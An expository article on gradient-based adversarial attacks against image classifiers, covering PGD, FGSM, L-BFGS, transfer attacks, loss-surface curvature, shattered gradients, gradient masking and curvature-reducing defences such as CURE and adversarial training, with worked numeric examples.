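# Gradient descent on neural-network inputs: rough loss surfaces and the design of adversarial attacks

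## What does an attacker optimise when it changes an input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong. Mądry and Kolter give a standard example in *Adversarial Robustness*. An image classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, but labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence once a pattern too faint for a person to notice is added. The pattern looks like random noise, but an attacker computes it, usually with gradient descent, the same family of methods that engineers use to train the network. Attacks on simpler classifiers date back to at least 2004, and attacks on deep networks to 2013.

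### Training and attack

An image classifier takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel (three in a colour picture). Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose label is known. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

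Training lowers this loss by moving the network's weights, θ, while the images stay as they are. An attack leaves the weights alone and moves the image. In the notation of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, training solves

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y)

and an attack on the finished network solves

maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ inside an allowed set.

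Here x is the image, y its correct label, and δ the change, with one entry for each pixel value. Since θ and y are now fixed, we can write the loss as L(x + δ).

Training and attacks both use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers, to compute the gradients they need. Training needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, while an attack continues the calculation back to the pixels to get the input gradient, ∇L(x). This gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The loss as a function of the image, with the weights frozen, is the input loss surface. Its coordinates are pixel values rather than weights, so properties of the surface that training descends may not hold for it. The input loss surface of Inception v3, one of the networks attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini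 and Wagner, 2016), has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 dimensions.

### Limits and projection

Without a limit on δ, the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of the pig with one of a real airliner. Two limits are common. A per-pixel (ℓ∞) limit stops any input value from changing by more than ε. A Euclidean (ℓ2) limit bounds the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both are meant to approximate what a person would not notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

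The per-pixel and Euclidean limits permit different changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses a per-pixel limit of 3/255 and a Euclidean limit of 5. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 3/255 produces a Euclidean change of 4.6, so the two limits nearly agree for changes spread over the whole image. They differ for concentrated changes, because the Euclidean limit would let an attacker switch 25 values from fully off to fully on, while the per-pixel limit does not allow switching even one.

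A gradient step may move the image past the limit. Projection then moves it to the nearest allowed point. Under a per-pixel limit, projection clips δ, so any entry above ε becomes ε and any entry below −ε becomes −ε. Under a Euclidean limit, if δ is too long, projection scales all of it down to the maximum length. A further clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step and the projection.

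An attack that raises the loss L can still be called gradient descent, because maximising L is the same as minimising −L. Descent on −L subtracts its gradient, −∇L, which is the same as adding ∇L, the step that gradient ascent on L takes. Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, shows code that does this. It gives an ordinary training optimiser minus the cross-entropy as its loss and δ as its variable, then clips δ to ±2/255 after each step. Thirty plain steps are enough to make ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, stop labelling the pig as a pig. A targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, needs no change of sign because it lowers the loss for that label.

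### One step by hand

Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and a network with two classes. Let m be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose that m changes by −4, 0.5 and −0.1 per unit of the first, second and third pixel, and that at x the network gives the right class a probability p of 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. With two classes the input gradient equals −(1 − p) times the gradient of m:

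∇L(x) = −0.2 × (−4, 0.5, −0.1) = (0.8, −0.1, 0.02).

A plain gradient step moves the image in proportion to this vector. With a step size of 0.2,

δ = 0.2 × (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) = (0.16, −0.02, 0.004).

With a per-pixel limit of 0.1, the first entry is too large. Clipping it gives δ = (0.10, −0.02, 0.004) and the new image (0.60, 0.18, 0.804). This change lowers m by 0.41, reduces the probability of the right class to 0.73, and raises the loss to 0.320.

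With a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the same step is too long at 0.161, so projection multiplies every entry by 0.62 and returns (0.099, −0.012, 0.002). Unlike clipping, this keeps the changes to the pixels in the same proportions.

A second step from the clipped image uses a larger gradient, (1.09, −0.14, 0.03), because 1 − p has grown to 0.27. The first pixel stays at its limit. The changes to the other two reach only −0.047 and 0.009, still well short of the 0.1 allowed in either direction. This is one reason later attacks keep only the sign of each gradient entry.

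### What the attacker has to know

The calculation above used the network's weights. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) uses the term "white-box" for attacks that draw on the model's outputs and gradients in this way. An attacker without that access can build or borrow a surrogate model, compute an adversarial example on it, and present that example to the target model. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) defines a transfer attack this way.

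An attack can succeed even with a crude surrogate for the target model. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained their surrogates on only 100 files, compared with 500 for the real detectors, and evaded detection almost as often as they did with full knowledge of the detectors.

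Transfer attacks lose more strength against a network trained to resist attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself reduced its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, to 50.0%. Robust accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training. A transfer attack can therefore fail because the surrogate's surface differs from the target's, even if the target's own surface is easy to climb.

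### Four difficulties behind the word "rough"

A slice of the input loss surface along one direction is a curve of loss against distance d. If the curve is concave, it is shaped like an arch, and a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. It has no lower side peaks, so a search that keeps moving uphill in small enough steps reaches the top. The loss of a neural network is not concave in its input, so its curve can have several humps. The top of a low hump is a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than at some point further away.

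Curvature describes how the slope changes along the way. Close to the starting point,

L(d) ≈ L(0) + g·d + ½·h·d²,

where g is the slope and h the curvature. Let g = 1. Judged by slope alone, a step of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.1. If h = −20, the loss peaks at d = 0.05 with a gain of 0.025, and at d = 0.1 the gain has gone back to zero. If h = +20, the same step gains 0.2, double the forecast. With many pixels each direction has its own curvature, and the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, holds them all.

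To call such a surface "rough" is to run together four difficulties that can occur separately.

When the loss has many local maxima, the starting point determines which one the attack reaches. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the descent from several random points close to the original image. If the maxima are all about equally high, it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

**The gradient can change quickly**, as in the case h = −20 above. It is correct where the attacker computes it but no longer accurate a short distance away. This problem can be as severe on a surface with a single peak as on one with thousands, and the simplest remedy is to take shorter steps.

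**Unequal curvature across directions.** Plain gradient ascent can perform badly even on a smooth surface if the curvature differs between directions. Suppose the loss falls away from its only peak by 50a² + ½b², where a and b are the distances from the peak in two pixels. A step of size α multiplies a by (1 − 100α) and b by (1 − α). With α = 0.01, the first pixel reaches the peak in one step, while the second still has 37% of its distance left after 100 steps. Any α above 0.02 makes the first pixel jump back and forth across the peak, landing further away each time.

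**A gradient close to zero.** A plain step is proportional to the gradient, so it barely changes the input where the loss is nearly flat. In the three-pixel example the gradient includes the factor 1 − p, so if the network gave the right class a probability of 99.9999%, the gradient would be a millionth of the gradient of m. In targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of their cross-entropy objective averaged 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the clean image and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the closest adversarial example. They also found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line between the two, so the flat stretch came from the softmax applied to the logits.

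Flat regions also stopped the earliest gradient attack on neural networks. Biggio and colleagues took steps of fixed length, with projection, against support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and small neural networks. The neural networks seemed much harder to attack. For most malicious files, the attack halted after a few steps, which they attributed to regions where the gradient was close to zero. The attack started making progress again when they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

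In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) deliberately produced the same failure. They trained two support vector machines on two-dimensional toy data that differed only in a parameter that sets how far each training point's influence reaches. Both classified every test point correctly. On the model with the longer reach, gradient descent moved two sample points to the decision boundary. On the other model, which was almost flat over large areas, the same points moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps to reach it. An attack that fails in this way is weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking.

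### The L-BFGS attack of 2013

The first adversarial examples for deep networks came from a more elaborate optimiser than plain descent. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed a wrong label t and looked for the smallest Euclidean change that would produce it, with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately, because the network makes the problem non-convex, the counterpart of non-concave when the aim is to minimise. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the method minimises

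c·‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t),

a weighted sum of the squared length of the change and the loss for the wrong label. It repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest change that works.

The optimiser was L-BFGS, short for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno. Newton's method, the classical way to use curvature, needs the whole Hessian, which has about 72 billion entries for an input of 268,203 values. L-BFGS instead stores its last few steps and the change in the gradient over each one, and estimates the curvature from these. It can then take longer steps in directions where the surface bends little and shorter steps where it bends a lot.

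Szegedy and colleagues used the attack to make AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, label a range of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Many of their examples also fooled networks with other designs or other training data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that random sampling around an image is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples because they are so sparse. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called the attack reliable but too computationally demanding to run inside a training loop.

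The box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps pixels between 0 and 1 without extra machinery. That is reason enough to choose it, so its use does not imply that plain descent had been tried on deep networks and had failed. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS among the available techniques but chose gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner later compared plain gradient descent, descent with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) and Adam (which also rescales the step for each coordinate). All three found adversarial examples of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster.

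## How much does the gradient change when the input moves slightly?

A gradient can change completely over a tiny distance, even on a function that looks almost perfectly straight. Take

f(t) = t + 0.01 sin(1000t).

The function f(t) = t + 0.01 sin(1000t) always stays within 0.01 of t, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000t), swings between −9 and 11 and repeats every 0.0063 units of t. If t were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a full swing would take less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. Increasing t raises f over longer distances, yet the slope is negative at 47% of all points, where a gradient step meant to raise f would decrease t instead. The swings largely cancel over longer distances, so the average slope on any stretch of length 0.1 is between 0.8 and 1.2.

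So a function can stay close to a straight line and still have an unstable gradient. The example also shows how oscillation, where the slope swings back and forth, differs from plain curvature, where the slope drifts steadily in one direction. Shorter steps are the usual remedy for curvature, but they help little on f, where they only take the attack to the top of the nearest ripple.

### Kinks in a piecewise linear network

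Most of the networks in these studies are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a chain of linear maps, so its logits are exactly linear in the pixels. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same units. At the border of a region, at least one neuron switches. The logits stay continuous there, but the gradient jumps because the neuron's contribution to it suddenly appears or vanishes.

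Two neurons and a single input are enough to show this:

r(x) = ReLU(x − 0.2) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The slope is 0 below x = 0.2, 1 between 0.2 and 0.5, and −1 above 0.5. The gradient at x = 0.499 is still 1, which doesn't indicate that the function starts to decrease at x = 0.5.

The loss is not quite piecewise linear, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved. With two classes, this curvature changes only the length of the input gradient inside a region, through the factor 1 − p in the earlier three-pixel example, and the gradient's direction changes only at a border. With more classes, the direction can also change inside a region as the probabilities of the wrong classes change.

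How often an attack meets a kink depends on how many linear regions lie along its path. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that the number of regions can in principle grow exponentially with depth. For a network with a single number as input, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the exact maximum, found by adding one to the width of each layer and multiplying the results. Three layers of 64 neurons each could therefore divide the input line into as many as 65³ = 274,625 regions.

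Real networks have far fewer regions than this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron makes a kink where its weighted sum crosses zero. Unless that sum oscillates wildly, it crosses zero only a few times, so each neuron adds a few kinks instead of multiplying those already there.

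They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. Before training, the count was very close to the number of neurons. It dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) repeated the count on ten trained copies of each of three network sizes and found similar results. So the network with three layers of 64 neurons has roughly 200 regions on a line. The exponential constructions are also fragile. About 3n neurons can produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, but most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights.

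Even so, kinks lie close to any given image. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 points to the nearest border as roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. For 192 neurons, that is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 by one brightness level moves the image by 0.11. The first border in the direction of an attack is usually further away than the nearest border in any direction, but the attack is still very likely to cross some borders.

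Whether that matters depends on the size of the jumps in the gradient, which a count of regions does not measure. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) counted regions along straight lines between images in much larger networks, from the VGG and ResNet families, and measured how far each network's output strayed from a straight line between its values at the two ends. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, the number of regions kept rising as the networks got wider, but the deviation from the straight line rose and then fell, roughly in step with the error on test images. Neighbouring regions can have nearly the same linear function, so a network can have many regions even where its output is nearly linear.

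This does not rule out oscillating gradients. The function f above would score extremely well on such a measure, with an average deviation of 0.006, but its slope changes sign hundreds of times per unit, so gradients have to be measured directly.

### Shattered gradients in untrained networks

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) measures this in a simple network with one input and one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and random, untrained weights. It computes the network's slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

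With one hidden layer, the slope behaved like a random walk. As the input increases, neurons switch on one at a time and each adds its own random weight to the slope, so slopes at neighbouring inputs stay similar. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, and the slope at one grid point gave practically no information about the slope at the next. The slopes of a 50-layer residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input, fell somewhere between the two.

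Their explanation relies on counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, each passing through one neuron per layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the gradients at two inputs depends only on how many paths are on for both.

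Suppose that each input switches on half of the N neurons in every layer, and that a quarter are on for both inputs. With a weight variance of 2/N, a standard choice for starting ReLU networks, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N/2 × 2/N = 1 and the covariance by N/4 × 2/N = 1/2. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

1/2ᴸ,

or about 0.001 for ten layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

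In a residual network the direct connection past each layer is always open for both inputs. Each layer now multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, so the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ. That is slower but still exponential. Practical residual networks add batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each neuron to mean zero and variance one across a batch of images. Some also multiply each layer's contribution by a small factor β. With both, the correlation falls only as about

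1/(β√L).

For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. The short formula is only approximate and would give 1 for β = 0.1. The residual networks used in many attack experiments are thus the kind that shattering affects least.

Applying this analysis to attacks raises two problems. The first is that it holds for random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network trains. The start of training was the right place for them to look because they wanted to explain why very deep networks without skip connections are hard to train, but an attacker attacks only the finished network.

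The other problem is that the theorem concerns what Balduzzi and colleagues call typical pairs of inputs, which share only half of their active neurons in each layer. An image and its slightly altered copy share far more. If a fraction s of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, the same counting gives a correlation of sᴸ. With 50 layers, s = 0.99 gives 0.61, while s = 0.9 gives 0.005. Depth therefore greatly amplifies small differences, but the result for two close neighbours depends on how many neurons switch between them, which the theorem does not cover. The 256-point grid did compare neighbours, though only for a single input value and untrained weights. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the similarity between gradients faded with depth much faster without skip connections. Those networks were untrained too,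 and the gradients belonged to 256 different photographs.

### Nearby gradients in trained networks

The best-known picture of an oscillating gradient in a trained image classifier comes from research on explaining what classifiers do. A sensitivity map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, and is meant to highlight the parts of the image that matter. These maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that the speckle arises because the derivatives fluctuate sharply when the input changes very slightly.

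In one experiment, researchers added a random noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, then moved in a straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. Along the way, they plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. The three derivatives fluctuated strongly, even though the two end images look identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly.

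A noise level of 0.01 is tiny for any one pixel, but it affects all of them. In Inception v3, the main network in the experiments, changing each of the 268,203 input values by that amount adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 5. The path probably crosses many region borders, so strong fluctuations are to be expected.

The plot is limited evidence about attacks because it covers one pixel in one image along one random direction, and it shows a class score instead of the loss. A single derivative can also change sharply while the gradient as a whole keeps roughly the same direction. Averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies made them visibly cleaner, as expected if the fluctuations were real and largely random. (Some later attacks average gradients in a similar way.) Smilkov and colleagues, who reported this result, still called their explanation a conjecture and noted that noise might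 clean up the maps for other reasons, such as its different effects on different textures. Later work often treats the explanation as settled. For instance, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) give it as the reason for smoothing their maps and cite the 2017 paper.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measures something more directly relevant to attacks: how stable the whole input gradient is when the image changes slightly. It compares ordinarily trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on attacked images. The ordinarily trained networks had noisy gradients, and randomly resizing the image during the attack reduced the noise. The adversarially trained networks had little noise to remove. However, the measure does not always separate the two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off Jiang and Chen chose grouped two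 of their four ordinarily trained networks with the adversarially trained ones.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They usually have a smooth activation function instead of a ReLU, and their attention layers multiply activations together. Their logits are therefore not piecewise linear and their gradients do not jump at borders, although a smooth gradient can still change very fast. Bacha and George compared smoothed maps from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They attributed a visible pattern of blocks in the transformer's maps to its 16 × 16 patches, and ResNet-50 seemed slightly less sensitive to noise than ResNet-18. These observations are about how the maps look, so they give little idea of how quickly a transformer's gradient changes direction.

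### Curvature in trained networks

There are far more measurements of curvature. A small move along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the matching eigenvalue is the rate of change. The loss bends sharply upwards in that direction if the eigenvalue is large and positive, sharply downwards if it is large and negative, and not at all if it is zero.

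Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, computed all 3,072 eigenvalues for a ResNet-18 at 100 random test images from CIFAR-10. They did the same for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A strictly local Hessian would be misleading in a ReLU network, because the second derivatives of the logits are exactly zero inside each linear region and all the bending happens at the kinks. So they took the gradient at two points a distance h apart and divided the difference by h:

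Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h,

where z is a direction of length 1. The choice of h sets the scale on which they look for bending.

Only a few of the eigenvalues were large, so the surface bends strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The gradient tends to point towards the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine between the two (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) averaged 0.43 across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore tends to move in the direction where a linear approximation of the loss becomes inaccurate soonest.

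They then trained the network for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples, and the curvature dropped sharply. They attacked both versions on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit of 4/255. One attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in every pixel and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The other was PGD. The robust accuracies were:

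| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the ordinary network, a single gradient is a poor guide over the whole distance of 4/255, but recomputing it seven times fools the network on almost every image. This is consistent with a curved surface, since extra steps would help far less if the gradient turned at random between steps. On the fine-tuned network, the surface is so nearly linear that following the first gradient alone produces most of the attack's effect.

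Curvature has a further effect that favours the attacker. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a mistake, g the slope and ν an upward curvature. In one dimension, the distance r to the nearest mistake solves

c = g·r + ½·ν·r².

With c = 1 and g = 1, the mistake occurs at r = 1 if the surface is straight and at r = 0.5 if its curvature is 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for images with many pixels, assuming the loss is roughly quadratic near the input. Upward curvature therefore makes the first gradient less accurate and brings adversarial examples closer. The researchers concluded that straighter surfaces make networks more robust, which seems to conflict with the older hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

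The same curvature affects the stability of sensitivity maps, because these maps are also gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) restates earlier geometric results on unstable explanation maps in terms of the input Hessian. Steady curvature could therefore make a map unstable, so an unstable map does not prove oscillation.

### Training that lowers curvature

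There is a simple reason why adversarial training should straighten the surface. It minimises the loss at the worst allowed change, which equals the ordinary loss plus the largest rise within the limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, suppose that the training image already sits at a local minimum of the loss. The slope there is zero, so for a Euclidean limit ε the largest rise is about

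½·σ·ε²,

where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adversarial training then acts as a penalty on σ that grows with the square of the limit. Real training images do not sit exactly at such minima, but the measurements agree with the prediction. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and in ResNet-50 on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), the largest eigenvalue fell as the training limit grew. It fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

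Ordinary training choices also affect the curvature. Zhang and colleagues studied several common ways of altering the training data, including blending two images, pasting a patch of one into another and blanking out a square. These mostly increased the curvature on CIFAR-10 but followed no clear pattern on ImageNette. Softening the training labels lowered the curvature on both datasets. Two networks of the same design can therefore have quite different input loss surfaces.

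To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds the term

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the training loss, where z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. It never trains on the loss of an attacked image. Under 20 steps of PGD with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. With CURE it reached 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. The price was a fall in accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

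CURE might have produced gradient masking instead of real robustness, so it was also tested with stronger attacks on a larger network. That network's robust accuracy fell only from 41.4% with 20 steps of PGD to 41.1% with 100. An attack that uses no gradients was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Lower curvature therefore seems to account for much of what adversarial training achieves, though not for the seven-point gap that remains between CURE and adversarial training on ResNet-18.

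Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the loss instead of the gradient. Their quantity γ is the largest error that a straight-line forecast makes anywhere inside the limit:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and tracked γ for a per-pixel limit of 8/255. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 is very large for a cross-entropy loss, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the right class a probability of 0.00005.

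Training against a weak attack can produce a very irregular loss surface and gradient masking. Some of the roughest surfaces in this literature come from networks trained this way, and we can learn little from them about ordinary networks.

Qin and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss, one for γ and one for the size of the slope. On CIFAR-10, they tested this network and an adversarially trained one with a weak attack and then a very strong one. Robust accuracy fell from 54.2% to 51.1% with the penalties and from 56.8% to 48.8% with adversarial training, so the adversarially trained network would seem more robust if tested only with the weak attack. On ImageNet, the penalties gave a robust accuracy of 47% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Training was five times faster than adversarial training because the search for the worst forecast error needs far fewer steps.

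### Which measurements show oscillation?

Two gradients can differ because the surface bends steadily between them or because it ripples. If the slope changes by 10 over a distance of 0.1, both explanations fit. To tell them apart one needs gradients at several points along the same line, close enough together to catch the slope turning back. By that test the measurements sort as follows:

| Measurement | Networks | What it compares | What it can show |
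|---|---|---|---|
| Regions along a line (Hanin and Rolnick) | Small, before and after training | Positions of the kinks | Where the gradient jumps, not how far |
| Slopes on a grid (Balduzzi and colleagues) | Untrained, one input value | 256 successive slopes | Oscillation |
| Derivatives along a path (Smilkov and colleagues) | Trained classifier | One pixel in one image | Oscillation, in one example |
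| Gradient stability (Jiang and Chen) | Trained, with and without adversarial training | Whole gradients at nearby points | Fast change of either kind |
| Hessian eigenvalues (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Trained, with and without adversarial training | Rate of change of the gradient | Curvature |
| Forecast error γ (Qin and colleagues) | Adversarially trained | Loss against a straight-line forecast | Departure from a straight line, of either kind |

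The direct evidence of oscillation in trained image classifiers is a single plot, while strong curvature appears in several networks and on several datasets. The noise that Jiang and Chen found in ordinary gradients is also consistent with oscillation. In the ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, any oscillation was too weak to stop PGD from increasing the loss, since seven steps were enough to fool the network on almost every image.

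## Why can a single gradient step still fool a network?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from about 95% to 38% with one signed gradient step of 4/255. If the gradient changed at random over that step, the attack would hardly do better than random noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. Most researchers in 2014 instead attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity or overfitting.

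### Many tiny changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x, and a change δ raises the score by w·δ. Under a per-pixel limit ε, the attacker gains most by moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

ε·m·n.

The rise grows with the number of input values, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the rise is 0.08 for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels and 27 for the 268,203 input values of Inception v3. Carlini and Wagner later made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

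The formula overstates the effect of size, because weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that engineers normally start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron. This keeps signals at the same strength from layer to layer. For a single neuron connected to d pixels, the typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the rise grows as

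ε·d/√d = ε·√d.

If the weights follow a bell curve, their average size is 0.8/√d. With ε = 0.01, the rise is 0.22 for the MNIST digit and 4.1 for the Inception image. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically changes either score by only 0.01, because most of the pixels' effects cancel. The attack therefore changes the larger image's score about 400 times as much as noise of the same size.

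Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of their design. The theorems do not cover residual networks. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds input values but no information. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries still grew in proportion to √d, so the larger images were easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

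None of this would matter for deep networks if they were far from linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they are not, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. ReLUs are linear on either side of zero, and engineers tune even the S-shaped sigmoid units to spend most of their time in the straight middle part of the curve. The prediction was that an attack designed for a linear model should also work on a deep one, so they tried FGSM, the single signed step:

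| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Turning the image slightly towards the gradient, without taking signs, also reliably produced adversarial examples.

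An ε of 0.25 is a large change, a quarter of the range from black to white. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank. The high error rates show that the gradient at the starting image is still useful at that distance, but not that the loss surface is linear, since a curved surface can also rise a long way in that direction.

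### Proofs for networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove much more about networks with random weights. In the theorems below, the network has one output, f(x), whose sign determines which of two classes it assigns to the input x. The input has d values and is scaled to length √d, so a typical value has magnitude about 1.

A random linear function illustrates why one small step can be enough. If its weight vector has length 1, its output is usually around 1 or −1 and its gradient has length 1, so a step of length about 1 can flip the sign. For an input with d values, that step is 1/√d of the input's length, or about 0.2% when d = 268,203.

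*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves nearly the same result for deep networks. The proof assumes a fixed number of fully connected ReLU layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given input and most choices of weights, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, flips the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent with small enough steps does the same.

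The proof shows that the gradient cannot become small near the input. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive neurons set to zero. Close to the input, few of the clearly active neurons switch off. Each matrix also has far more columns than rows, so it can lose many columns and still span every direction in the next layer. The gradient's length therefore stays above a positive constant throughout a ball around the input, and following the gradient far enough changes the output by more than its starting value.

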